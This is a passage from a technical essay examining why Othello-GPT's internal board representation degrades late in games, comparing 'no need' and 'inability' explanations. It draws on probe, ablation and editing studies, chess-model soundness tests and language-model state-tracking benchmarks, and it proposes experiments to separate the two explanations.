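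Together, these approximations can produce a board that follows individual flips. Cao and colleagues compared 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same positions that didn't flip that disc. The difference between the probe's scores for "mine" and "yours" on that disc changed by about 14 logits, which multiplies or divides the odds by roughly a million. But the test covered only moves between about 10 and 34, so it doesn't show whether the model follows flips equally well near the end of the game.

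### Do single neurons really carry out the rules?

The evidence that individual neurons apply rules for flipping discs is mixed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* tested a family of such rules. Each rule specified a disc that is already "yours", a direction, and the number of "mine" discs between that disc and the new one. The thesis assigned neurons to a rule if they were clearly more active when the rule applied.

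For a given move, the test kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the layer with their averages. If the assigned neurons were responsible for the flips, the probe should still have shown the right discs flipping. But the result was no better than with every neuron replaced, except in later layers, where the test left many more neurons intact.

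The thesis calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and says the code may have had a bug. The result also fits a weaker version of the idea, in which many neurons each contribute a little to every flip, so keeping only a few would not be enough to reproduce it. Even in the example that led to the A4 rule, the rule accounted for only 20–25% of the shift in C4 between the first two layers.

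### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The model also has to compute the legal moves from its internal board. A move is legal if it fits at least one of 1,036 patterns, each a combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of discs to flip.

The 2024 project found 610 neurons whose activity matched a group of patterns that all make the same move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99 over 60,000 boards. In the fifth to seventh layers alone, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons for several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

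The researchers then switched these neurons off. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, while other squares changed by only 0.03%. In the last layer, it raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower it. The researchers suggested that this lowering helps the model give all legal moves the same probability. For example, a move that is legal along three lines might otherwise get a higher score than one legal along a single line.

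*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such neurons with decision trees. Each tree predicted a neuron's activity through a series of yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions per prediction. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees kept legal-move accuracy high, while replacing them with their average activity reduced it sharply.

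A more targeted experiment switched off only the neurons that the trees linked to one three-square pattern. As a control, it switched off the same neurons where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, these are the shares of positions in which the move lost most of its probability:

| Probability after the neurons are off | Targeted pattern | Control pattern |
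|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter for their patterns, but in about two thirds of the targeted positions the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. The paper concludes that its account leaves out other prediction mechanisms. These could include a shortcut, but they could also be pattern neurons that the trees failed to describe. A tree with four questions is too small to describe a pattern of five or more squares, and such patterns should become more common as the board fills up.

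Pattern neurons use disc colours, so they still depend on the internal board. But they can identify a legal move before the whole board is correct, because the model needs to read only one line correctly to tell that a move is legal. Suppose three lines each make a move legal, and the model independently misreads each one 10% of the time. It will misread at least one line 27% of the time, but all three only 0.1% of the time.

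This could explain some moves-before-board cases even under the "minimum set" test, if the model recognises a move through a different line from the one in the set. But it helps only with legal moves, because to exclude an illegal move, the model has to avoid a false match on every line. Late in the game, fewer empty squares remain where a false match could happen.

### Which components could bypass the board?

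Some of the model's neurons respond mainly to the move number. They get this number from the positional encoding, a vector that marks each place in the sequence. The move number helps the model predict legal moves because some squares, such as corners, can't be legal in the first few moves but often are later. Late in the game, such neurons could raise the scores of all the empty squares. The 2024 project suggested that these neurons adjust the scores by stage of the game, but did not test how the model uses them.

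The logit lens also shows that, in early layers, empty squares next to a disc tend to score higher than other illegal moves. A legal move must be next to a disc, though not every empty square next to a disc is legal. Checking for a neighbouring disc doesn't require knowing the discs' colours, but late in the game almost every empty square has one, so the check adds little to knowing which squares are empty.

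| Component | Information it uses | Relation to the board |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-square circuit | Moves played so far | Ignores disc colours |
| Neighbour rule | Which squares are filled | Ignores disc colours |
| Move-number neurons | Place in the sequence | Ignore the board |
| Local colour rules | Latest move and filled squares | Compute colours approximately |
| Colour copying | Rough boards and flips at earlier positions | Computes colours approximately |
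| Pattern neurons | Colours along particular lines | Find legal moves from the board |

The top three components could form a shortcut that uses no colour information, but the model's late predictions are too accurate for that to be the main method. The missing colour information could come from the approximate rules. Early layers would produce a rough board, pattern neurons would use it to find most of the legal moves, and later layers would correct both the board and the moves. The supposed alternative circuit would then be the ordinary board circuit working with an unfinished board, a form of the layer-by-layer refinement described earlier.

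### Local checks can be an algorithm run in parallel

The best guess from the 2024 project was that Othello-GPT has learned many independent rules of thumb instead of a single concise algorithm. A commenter on its write-up replied that any fast parallel computation can look like this, and gave the example of a circuit that adds two numbers.

We add two binary numbers by hand from right to left, carrying digits. A parallel circuit checks all the columns at once. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column further right produces one and every column in between passes it on. Together these checks always give the right sum, even though none of them looks like addition by itself.

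The rule for legal moves has a similar form. A move to an empty square is legal exactly when, in at least one direction, an unbroken run of one or more opponent's discs separates that square from one of the player's own discs. Checking all 1,036 patterns at once therefore finds all the legal moves on a known board and no others. We would expect pattern neurons if the model had learned this algorithm, so they aren't evidence of a late shortcut.

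Unlike the patterns, the colour rules are sometimes wrong. The commenter suggested that a collection of checks counts as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. The patterns meet this test, because they can be generated by taking every combination of square, direction and number of discs. Nobody has found such a description for the colour rules, and the project's researchers report that the A4 rule doesn't apply when shifted to other parts of the board.

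Even so, approximate rules may be close to the best the architecture allows, because the model can build only on partial results from earlier positions. If so, the errors come from a limit on what the model can compute, as the inability explanation requires.

### Do the moves still depend on the board after move 30?

Nanda and colleagues tested this by repeating their editing experiment on 1,000 positions after move 30. Changing one square of the internal board reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

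The test compares equal numbers of predicted and legal moves, so each illegal move the model predicts means it also missed a legal one. A position with any error therefore has at least two. An average of 0.112 errors per position means that the predictions matched the altered board completely in at least 94.4% of positions.

Some of these matches are automatic, because changing a disc doesn't always change the legal moves. But many changes did matter, since the model averaged 1.988 errors without an edit. In the original test, which was not limited to late positions, it averaged 2.72 errors without an edit, so late discs seem to affect the next move somewhat less, as the no-need explanation predicts. The edit removed 94% of the errors in the late test and 96% in the original one, so the predictions followed the board almost as closely in late positions.

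This makes it unlikely that the model often ignores the board late in the game. If it used only a shortcut in a fifth of these positions, and the edits there mattered as much as elsewhere, those positions alone would add about 0.40 errors to the average (0.2 × 1.988), more than three times the total Nanda and colleagues measured.

The result is much weaker evidence about the very end of the game, because the paper specifies only that the positions came after move 30. If they were spread evenly over moves 31 to 59, the last five moves would make up 17% of them. Edits that late might change few legal moves. If the model averaged 0.5 errors there without an edit, failing to respond to the edits at all would add less than 0.09 to the overall average. The result is therefore compatible with the model not using its board in the last few moves.

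Nanda and colleagues also don't say how many of the 1,000 positions showed the moves-before-board pattern, or report a separate result for those positions.

### Why a successful edit leaves room for a shortcut

A model can follow an edited board and still rely partly on another route. Suppose, as a simplified example, that it scores a move as

score = 0.4 × board + 0.6 × shortcut

where each term is +1 if that route finds the move legal and −1 if it doesn't. The model predicts the move if the score is positive. When both routes find the move legal, the score is 1. If an edit changes the board term to −1, the score is still 0.2, so the prediction stays the same. A stronger edit that pushes the board term to −3 lowers the score to −0.6, and the prediction now follows the edited board. The edit succeeds even though the shortcut normally has more weight.

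Researchers choose the strength of an edit, and Baldwin had to tune it to get good results. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess-playing transformer should become exponentially weaker as the input gets longer to keep the outputs valid. If the same holds for Othello-GPT, a strength that works well early in the game could overpower other routes later.

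Another complication is self-repair, in which later layers undo a change made in an earlier one. In one example in *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the change persisted.

Nanda and colleagues found that an edit has to cover enough layers to change the predictions. They suspected that this was due to self-repair as well as the leftover information in the residual stream mentioned earlier. In their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the edit changes only the last position in the sequence, so attention can still bring in information about the true board from earlier positions.

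Baldwin's experiments support this. Baldwin replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with a vector calculated from a different board, rather than changing one square. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best at the fourth and fifth layers. If the replacement came too early, the board mostly reverted to the true one, and if it came too late, the new vector lacked information that the model needed to calculate legal moves.

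Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, which overcomes self-repair but also hides how much occurs. Their late-game result shows that a persistent change to the board controls the model's moves, but it doesn't show how much the unedited model depends on the board at that position. During self-repair, the model may be recomputing the same board from the earlier moves, so the repair isn't evidence of a shortcut.

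An experiment in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* shows how much information can arrive through attention. Just before the last MLP, the paper removed everything the second to seventh layers had added at the current position, but kept the output of the last attention step. The share of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%, so the last attention step and the first layer's information are nearly enough to pick a legal move. But attention can also read the current position, so its output could still come from the ordinary board.

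### Does the board's influence fade as the game goes on?

Hazineh and colleagues edited the model's activations one layer at a time and found that the edits had weaker effects late in the game. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the model on each. They changed the activations after B so that the probe read the board that A would have produced. If the model used that board, its scores for the following move should resemble those after A. They measured the resemblance with cosine similarity, averaged over 50 games.

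The edits worked best in the middle layers and earlier in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect on the predictions, although the probe was about as accurate there as in the other layers. Model depth also mattered. A one-layer model contained a readable board but didn't seem to use it, while a model with four layers and one attention head gave results similar to the full model's.

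Hazineh and colleagues suggest that in late games the model might rely only on "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves that don't reflect the rules. Taken literally, this conflicts with the late-game edits by Nanda and colleagues. The weaker effect has at least two other possible causes:

- An edit to a single layer leaves the later layers free to repair the board, and they may have more information to do so after a long game.
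- Late in the game, most of the 60 scores belong to filled squares, which should score low after either move. The two sets of scores may then already be similar before the edit, leaving less room for it to increase the similarity.

Nanda and colleagues counted changes in the predicted legal moves, which tests more directly whether the model uses its internal board. Their result makes a complete switch to surface statistics unlikely across most of the late game, but a partial switch would fit both experiments.

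### Does the model track the discs that matter more accurately?

If the board is inaccurate because the model doesn't need to compute it, the errors should fall mainly on squares that don't affect the legal moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) applied linear probes to an Othello transformer they had trained. At every layer, the probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next legal moves than on squares that don't, and the gap grew with depth.

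They also measured where the training signal for each square came from by dividing the gradient into three parts. The direct part improves the next-move prediction at the same position. The second is the pre-caching part described earlier. The third, "circuit sharing", covers changes to the shared weights from all other paths through the network.

They then retrained the model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. At each step, they calculated how far each part moved the representation of a square towards its final form. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals, where higher values mean a larger contribution:

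| Source of training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct training signal is indistinguishable from zero. The model still learns to represent them, mostly because it uses the same weights in positions where those squares do matter, and to a lesser extent because it prepares for later moves. Training has less influence on how accurately the model represents these squares, because their combined signal is clearly weaker than the signal for squares that affect the next move.

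This could produce a late drop in accuracy even if the model's accuracy on each kind of disc stayed constant throughout the game. Suppose it mislabels 0.5% of the discs that matter for the next move and 1.5% of those that don't. If the share that doesn't matter rises from 40% to 80%, the overall error rate rises from 0.9% to 1.3%.

Rofin and colleagues don't break down their results by move number, so the size of this effect in real games is unknown. The squares that don't matter could also be harder to track, for example because they have flipped more often. But the gap widened in later layers. If difficulty were the only reason, we might expect it to narrow there as the model corrects its remaining errors.

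### What this means for need and ability

The no-need explanation is most plausible when applied to individual discs. The model represents discs more accurately when they affect the next move, but edits to its internal board show that it still uses the board in most positions after move 30. A late-game shortcut that would make the board completely unnecessary is still hypothetical, and the components that ignore disc colours are too crude to be one.

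If the model is unable to compute the board accurately late in the game, its local rules are a plausible source of the errors. It seems to compute colours with these approximate rules, which later layers have to correct, and some of the rules probably fail more often on a full board. But the model corrected all of the few documented late errors with layers left over, which is weak evidence against it having too few layers.

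Both explanations may therefore describe parts of the same process. The model would rely on approximate rules because an exact calculation is difficult, and training would mainly correct the errors that change the predicted moves. Fewer errors change those moves late in the game, so more of them would remain.

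## Do models of chess and language also lose track of the state in long sequences?

Chess and language models both lose track of the state in long sequences, but the causes seem to differ. When researchers rewarded chess models for representing the board correctly, the models did so almost perfectly throughout the game, so their architecture had not been the limit. Large language models lose track of the state even when asked for it directly, so their errors can't be explained by not needing to compute it.

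### Why is chess a useful comparison?

In chess, captures remove pieces, so the board empties as the game goes on. Knowing which squares are empty is never nearly enough to determine the legal moves. To tell whether a move is legal, a model needs to know what kind of piece is moving, whether anything blocks its path and whether the move would leave the player's own king in check. Even with only two kings and a rook left, the position of every piece can matter.

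The no-need explanation therefore gives little reason to expect the model's internal board to be less accurate late in a chess game. If accuracy fell anyway, the long move history would be a more likely cause.

Empty squares in chess also distort the measurement, in the opposite direction from Othello. Suppose a probe never mislabels an empty square, but mislabels 5% of the pieces when all 32 are on the board and 10% when 10 are left. Its accuracy over all 64 squares would rise from 97.5% to 98.4%, even though its error rate on pieces doubled.

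### What did the first chess models show?

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, which let them test the model without a probe. They gave it the start of a game plus the square of a piece, and checked whether it predicted a legal destination. The predicted destination was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for another piece that could move.

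All 1,000 test positions came after 51 to 100 moves, so the model could track fairly long games. But the test included no earlier positions, so we can't tell from these results whether the model's tracking got worse as games went on.

The kinds of mistakes are more informative. These are the numbers of illegal predictions in the 1,000 positions, for the piece that moved next:

| Mistake | 15,000 training games | 200,000 training games |
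|---|---|---|
| Moving a piece as if it were another type | 168 | 1 |
| Moving through a blocking piece | 48 | 10 |
| Leaving the king in check | 40 | 12 |

With more training, the model almost stopped confusing piece types. The remaining mistakes mostly involved facts that depend on several pieces. Limiting attention to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, lowered the share of legal predictions only from 97.7% to 95.8%. Older information could still reach the prediction by passing from token to token over several layers.

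Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used much more data, 16 million human games, and read the board with linear probes:

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Squares labelled correctly at the best layer | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Layer with the most accurate board | 6 | 12 |

The deeper model made less than half as many errors about the board. We would expect this if depth were a limit, but the model also had twice as many parameters. It didn't match the smaller model's accuracy until layer 12. But in Othello, Hazineh and colleagues found that the board representation at a given layer was about equally accurate in models of different depths. So the deeper chess model seems to have spread the same work over more layers, instead of finishing early and using the extra layers for corrections.

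Karvonen also erased a piece from the model's internal board and checked whether the model's moves were legal with that piece gone. In the 16-layer model, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. The chess model therefore uses its internal board, as Othello-GPT does. These figures, like the accuracies above, are averages over whole games, so they don't show whether anything changes late in the game.

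### Can an opponent force chess models into mistakes?

A model is *sound* if its prediction is legal after every possible legal sequence. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess models for soundness. All had 12 layers and 86 million parameters. There were six training sets, three of random games and three of games by human players or chess engines, and four training methods:

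- ordinary next-token prediction
- prediction of all legal continuations at once, with equal probability for each
- each of these two methods with an added *board loss*, which also rewards the model when a linear probe on its last layer reads the right board

Each model played Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose White's moves in five ways. These are the results for the model trained by ordinary prediction on 10 million random games:

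| How White chose its legal moves | Games in which the model failed |
|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move the model considered most likely | 17.2% |
| The move the model considered least likely | 51.6% |
| The move that made the board probe most wrong | 54.1% |
| The move that made an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

None of the 24 models was sound. Yet this model's moves were legal 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games.

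The failure rates overstate how often the model lost track of the pieces, because wrongly predicting that the game was over also counted as a failure. Against random moves, only 9.3% of games ended with an illegal move. In another 58%, the model predicted the end of the game too early.

Familiar positions also made some models look better than they were. The ordinary model trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40% of games against the strongest opponent. When the games began with 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening, it failed in 86%. Longer random openings caused more failures, but they also produced stranger positions, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length. Othello-GPT depended much less on familiar play in the tests by Vafa and colleagues.

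### Do the chess models use the board that the probe reads?

In the model above, an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible caused fewer failures than random moves did. If wrong boards caused illegal moves, this opponent should have been effective. When the model did make an illegal move against it, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 14.4% of cases. In the rest, the model predicted the move even though the board in its activations ruled it out. Most of these mistakes must therefore have come from the step that turns a board into moves, or from a computation that doesn't use this board.

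Balogh and Jelasity also compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which to change the activations to improve the predicted move, and the other is the direction that improves the probe's board. The cosine distance between them is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The averages for the 24 models ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, so the changes that improve the board at this layer are almost completely unrelated to those that improve the move.

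They conclude that in most of the models, the board has no causal role in predicting moves. But their probes read only the last layer, which is too late to support this conclusion. A model could use its board in the middle layers to find the legal moves, then keep the board in later layers without using it. An error in the board at that point would not affect the move, and the two gradients would be nearly perpendicular.

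Karvonen's edits to single layers support this objection. Without any edit, 41.0% of the eight-layer model's moves were legal on the altered board. The best single-layer edit, in the middle of the network, raised this to 85.5%, but editing the last layer raised it only to 42.5%. Hazineh and colleagues also found that, in Othello, edits to the last two layers had no visible effect. The last-layer results therefore don't show whether the chess models need an accurate board earlier in the computation.

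### Does rewarding an accurate board help?

The closest match to Othello-GPT's late drop in accuracy is in the appendix to Balogh and Jelasity's paper. Their probes became steadily worse at labelling pieces as the game went on, but accuracy over the whole board stayed high because most squares were empty.

The probes' labels could explain part of this drop. They classify pieces as white or black instead of "mine" or "yours", and colour labels like these made linear probes fail on Othello-GPT. Early in a chess game, a probe can predict many pieces' colours from their location, because most white pieces are still on White's side of the board. Location becomes a weaker clue as the pieces spread out.

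The added board loss removed most of the errors. Here *piece accuracy* counts only squares that hold a piece or that the probe labels as holding one. All the models in this table also trained on next-token prediction:

| Training games | Piece accuracy without board loss | With board loss | Legal moves without board loss | With board loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 60.05% | 95.46% | 96.34% | 96.12% |
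| 2 million random | 78.56% | 99.89% | 99.14% | 98.83% |
| 10 million random | 88.12% | 100.00% | 99.86% | 99.85% |
| 16 million human | 91.82% | 99.99% | 99.85% | 99.83% |

An average accuracy that rounds to 100.00% leaves almost no room for a drop late in the game. A 12-layer transformer is therefore able to compute the board late in a chess game and store it in its last layer. The ordinary models had the same architecture, so the architecture can't be why their last-layer boards were inaccurate.

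In only one of the 12 pairs of models that differed only in the board loss did the model trained with it play more legal moves, and the gain was 0.04 percentage points. If a nearly perfect board doesn't improve the predicted moves, ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to compute one. This supports the explanation that models lose track of the board because they don't need it, even in chess, where I would have expected the pieces to matter until the end.

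This is limited evidence about Othello-GPT, for two reasons. The ordinary chess models may already have computed an accurate board in their middle layers, in which case the board loss only made them keep it until the last layer. The chess board is also easier to update. A chess move names the squares a piece leaves and reaches, and changes at most four squares, whereas the flips in Othello depend on the colours of other discs.

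### What happens beyond the training length?

Balogh and Jelasity trained their chess models only on games of up to 150 moves. Many of the models failed abruptly once a game passed that length, especially those trained on large datasets to predict all legal continuations. The rules of chess don't change at move 150, so the failure is due only to the game's length.

The models' failures past move 150 have at least two possible causes. The models use the GPT-2 architecture, which adds a separate learned vector at each position, and training never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond those in the training games. The models may also have learned that every game is over by move 150, and wrongly predicting the end of a game counts as a failure.

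Neither cause applies to Othello-GPT. Its training games ran to the end, so it saw the late positions where its board becomes less accurate.

### Do language models lose track when the question asks for the state?

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates the length of a sequence from the difficulty of tracking it. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model between 8 and 64,000 updates to a few variables and asks for their final values. Each sequence comes in four versions:

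- **Fixed values:** every update repeats the variable's first value.
- **Overwriting:** an update replaces a variable's value with a new one.
- **Adding:** an update can also add a number to the variable's current value.
- **Swapping:** an update can also exchange the values of two variables.

In the median problem with fixed values or overwriting, changing a value would affect the final answer at only 8% of the steps, compared with about 75% with adding or swapping.

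The benchmark tested four models released in September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well with fixed values and overwriting, but with adding and swapping, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The decline therefore depends on both the length of the input and the number of earlier updates that determine the answer.

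The benchmark usually has 15 to 25 tokens per update, so 10,000 tokens contain roughly 400 to 700 updates. These models can therefore track far more updates than the 60 moves of an Othello game, but they are much larger than Othello-GPT.

Smaller models are a closer comparison to Othello-GPT. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also trained transformers with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates that ended with the correct values. They didn't fully learn the swapping version even at those lengths, while a recurrent architecture, Gated DeltaNet, did. Training rewarded the right state, so the transformers' failure is evidence of limited ability. Transformers without position vectors also got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, so untrained position vectors can't be the only cause of such failures.

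*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether accuracy declines only because the state becomes too complicated. It removed the early steps of a sequence and started the model from the state they would have produced. The model did better than when it had to process those steps itself, even though the state was equally complex. The number of steps was therefore a cause of the decline apart from the state's complexity, though the test used only 50 samples.

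*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. One task has 100 tables, each with three balls under five cups. The input lists swaps of cups, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. More swaps make the input longer, but the state stays the same size.

As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models' scores on the benchmark's tasks fell by as much as 80%, while their ability to find a fact in the input stayed fairly constant. At 512,000 tokens, leading models from mid-2026, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better than simple guessing strategies on the cups task and two similar tasks.

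Two changes to the tasks suggest how the models arrive at their answers. In a task about piles of coins, scores on short inputs fell by up to half when Yen and colleagues made most of the updates swaps instead of additions or removals. A model can add up coins in any order, but the result of several swaps depends on their order. In a task about a stock market's order book, listing the events backwards usually changed scores by less than three percentage points. The models therefore don't seem to work through the events one at a time, which is similar to how Othello-GPT applies approximate rules in parallel.

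### Does writing out intermediate states remove the decline?

A language model can write down the state after each update, read it back and apply the next one. The number of updates it can make in a row then depends on how much it writes rather than on its number of layers. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track states, especially when they reasoned in writing. Older models often failed after a certain number of steps.

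On long inputs, Yen and colleagues let models write between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens before answering. Scores sometimes improved up to 16,000 tokens but levelled off after that. Many models started copying out every update but ran out of tokens. In one cups problem, a Qwen 3.5 model stopped in the middle of swap 817 without giving an answer.

That model wrote more than it needed to. The question was about one table out of 100, so only about one swap in 100 mattered, and tracking just those would have taken a small fraction of the space. Some of the remaining decline therefore comes from how models use the space, and more space alone would not remove it.

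When writing down the state helps a language model, that suggests a limit on what the model can compute in a single pass through its layers, because the question and the required answer stay the same. Othello-GPT can't write down a board and read it back, so it has no way around such a limit. The language-model results show that a transformer can lose track of a state it needs, but mostly on sequences much longer than a game of Othello.

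## Which experiments would separate the explanations?

As a game of Othello goes on, the full board becomes less useful for predicting moves and probably also harder to compute, so a late drop in accuracy fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to change how useful the board is without changing how hard it is to compute, or the reverse. Seven kinds of experiment could help, and researchers have run parts of several, mostly on other games and tasks.

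### Demand, difficulty and a trade-off between them

The *demand* for a disc is how much the training loss would rise if the model got the disc's colour wrong. Its *difficulty* is how much computation the model needs to get the colour right. Demand is mostly high and difficulty low in the opening, while late in the game demand is mostly low and difficulty probably high. Comparing early and late positions therefore covers only two of the four combinations of demand and difficulty.

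The percentages below are invented. They show how accurately a probe would label discs in all four combinations under each explanation:

| Explanation | High demand, easy | High demand, hard | Low demand, easy | Low demand, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Inability | 99.5 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Trade-off | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.0 |

All three rows agree in the outer columns, which correspond to ordinary early and late positions, so only the two middle columns can separate the explanations.

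In a trade-off, as described earlier, the capacity needed for the late board reduces the loss more elsewhere. A simplified model shows what this predicts. Suppose the network uses an amount of capacity *r* on one type of disc, and its error on those discs is exp(−*r*/*h*), where a larger *h* means a harder disc. Let *D* be the demand, and let *c* be the price of capacity, meaning the loss that the same capacity could save elsewhere. Training then minimises

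*D* × exp(−*r*/*h*) + *c* × *r*

and the minimum is where

error = *c* × *h* / *D*

So the error grows with difficulty and shrinks with demand. In the table, a hard disc has twice the *h* of an easy one, and low demand means a third of the *D*. The error is therefore 0.5% for an easy disc in high demand, 1.0% for a hard disc in high demand, 1.5% for an easy disc in low demand, and 3.0% for a hard disc in low demand. Under the inability explanation, *r* has an upper limit, and once the network reaches it, raising the demand no longer reduces the error.

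The predictions in the no-need row depend on the network not computing the board wherever training doesn't reward it. If the network instead runs the same computation everywhere, it will still track easy discs accurately even when nothing uses them, and accuracy will fall only in the last column. The most informative combination is therefore high demand with hard discs, where the no-need explanation predicts high accuracy and the inability explanation predicts low accuracy.

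Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on Python sessions in which 64 commands shuffle the values of five variables. Print statements reveal part of the current state, and the model has to predict the output. The researchers varied the demand by changing how often the prints appear, and the difficulty by having each command either swap two values or rearrange all five.

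When the task used swaps, accuracy fell as the prints became rarer. The model didn't learn the version with full rearrangements. So both demand and difficulty mattered, as we'd expect from a trade-off. But each print also gives the model information about the state, so making prints rarer raises the difficulty as well as lowering the demand.

Siems and colleagues also trained a transformer and a recurrent network called DeltaNet from scratch, each with 280 million parameters, on sessions with full rearrangements. The version of DeltaNet designed for state tracking learned the task reliably, and the transformer did not. The task made the same demands on both, so the transformer's failure came from its architecture or from how it learns.

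### Locate the errors

The easiest experiment requires only the released Othello-GPT. Researchers would take late-game positions, record which discs a probe mislabels, and check whether the errors fall on discs that don't affect which moves are legal or on discs that are hard to track.

Researchers would need two measures of demand for each disc. To test whether the disc matters now, they can change its colour and see if the legal moves change, as Rofin and colleagues did. To test whether it matters later, they can play the same random moves from the true board and the altered one, and record the share of continuations in which the legal moves differ at any point. In the earlier example with only A1 and H1 empty, the disc on D1 doesn't matter now, but it matters one move later in every continuation.

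The number of times a disc has flipped is a simple measure of difficulty, but it can understate it. In the seven-move game described earlier, D6 flips only twice, but its second flip is part of a row that includes D5, which had already flipped four times. A better measure would be the length of the longest chain of flips that a disc's colour depends on. A newly placed disc scores 0, and a disc that flips scores one more than the highest score in its row, including the disc at the far end. D6 then scores 5.

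A logistic regression could include all of these predictors:

log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × (matters now) + β₂ × (matters later) + β₃ × (difficulty) + controls

If the model doesn't need the whole board, β₁ and β₂ should be clearly negative and β₃ close to zero. If it can't compute the board, β₃ should be positive and the other two close to zero. If there is a trade-off, both demand and difficulty should matter.

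The main confound is a disc's location. Discs near the centre have been on the board longest, so they have had more chances to flip, and they lie on more lines. The controls should include the square and the move number. Errors in the same game are correlated, so the uncertainty should be calculated over games, not individual discs.

The choice of games also matters. Cao and colleagues found an uneven mix of openings in a public collection of 990,623 random games, which they used themselves. By symmetry, each of Black's four possible first moves should appear in 25% of games, but E6 appears in only 10.78%. This imbalance could distort error rates for particular squares, although it doesn't make any game illegal.

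Researchers have run about half of this experiment. Rofin and colleagues found that probes are more accurate on discs that currently matter, which supports a role for demand. But their analysis leaves out difficulty and later usefulness, and it doesn't report late positions separately. Their model was also smaller than Othello-GPT, with 6 layers and vectors of 256 numbers, and they trained it only once. The "minimum set" test by Nanda and colleagues also singles out squares that matter, but it measures when the model gets them right and doesn't compare error rates between these squares and others.

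### Raise the demand

If the model doesn't compute the late board because it doesn't need to, rewarding an accurate board should fix it. The simplest way is to add a board loss:

total loss = move loss + λ × board loss

λ sets how much board accuracy counts in training, and the architecture stays the same. If the model doesn't need an accurate board late in the game, the late board will become about as accurate as the early one, with little harm to the predicted moves. If the architecture can't compute the late board, the errors will remain. If the model has to trade board accuracy against move prediction, the board will improve as λ grows, but the predicted moves may get worse.

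If training with a board loss made the internal board accurate late in the game, that would show that the architecture can compute it. It wouldn't show that the original weights could, because the new training changes them. It also wouldn't rule out that the network needed the late board all along but ordinary training failed to find weights that compute it. A board loss supplies the correct contents of every square after every move, while ordinary training supplies only one randomly chosen legal move each time. The extra information could help training find those weights.

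Giving late moves more weight in the ordinary loss avoids this problem because it gives the network no new information. If the errors arise because the network has little need to compute the late board, the added weight should make the internal board more accurate for discs that affect late moves, but should do little for discs that affect no remaining move.

Another option is to make the model predict the colour of a randomly chosen square at the end of the game, so that every disc matters until the end. Predicting the final disc count would also make every disc matter, but it would be easier to solve with a shortcut. A move that flips *f* discs changes the difference between the players' totals by 1 + 2*f*, so the network could find the count from a running sum, without storing the board, if it computed how many discs each move flipped.

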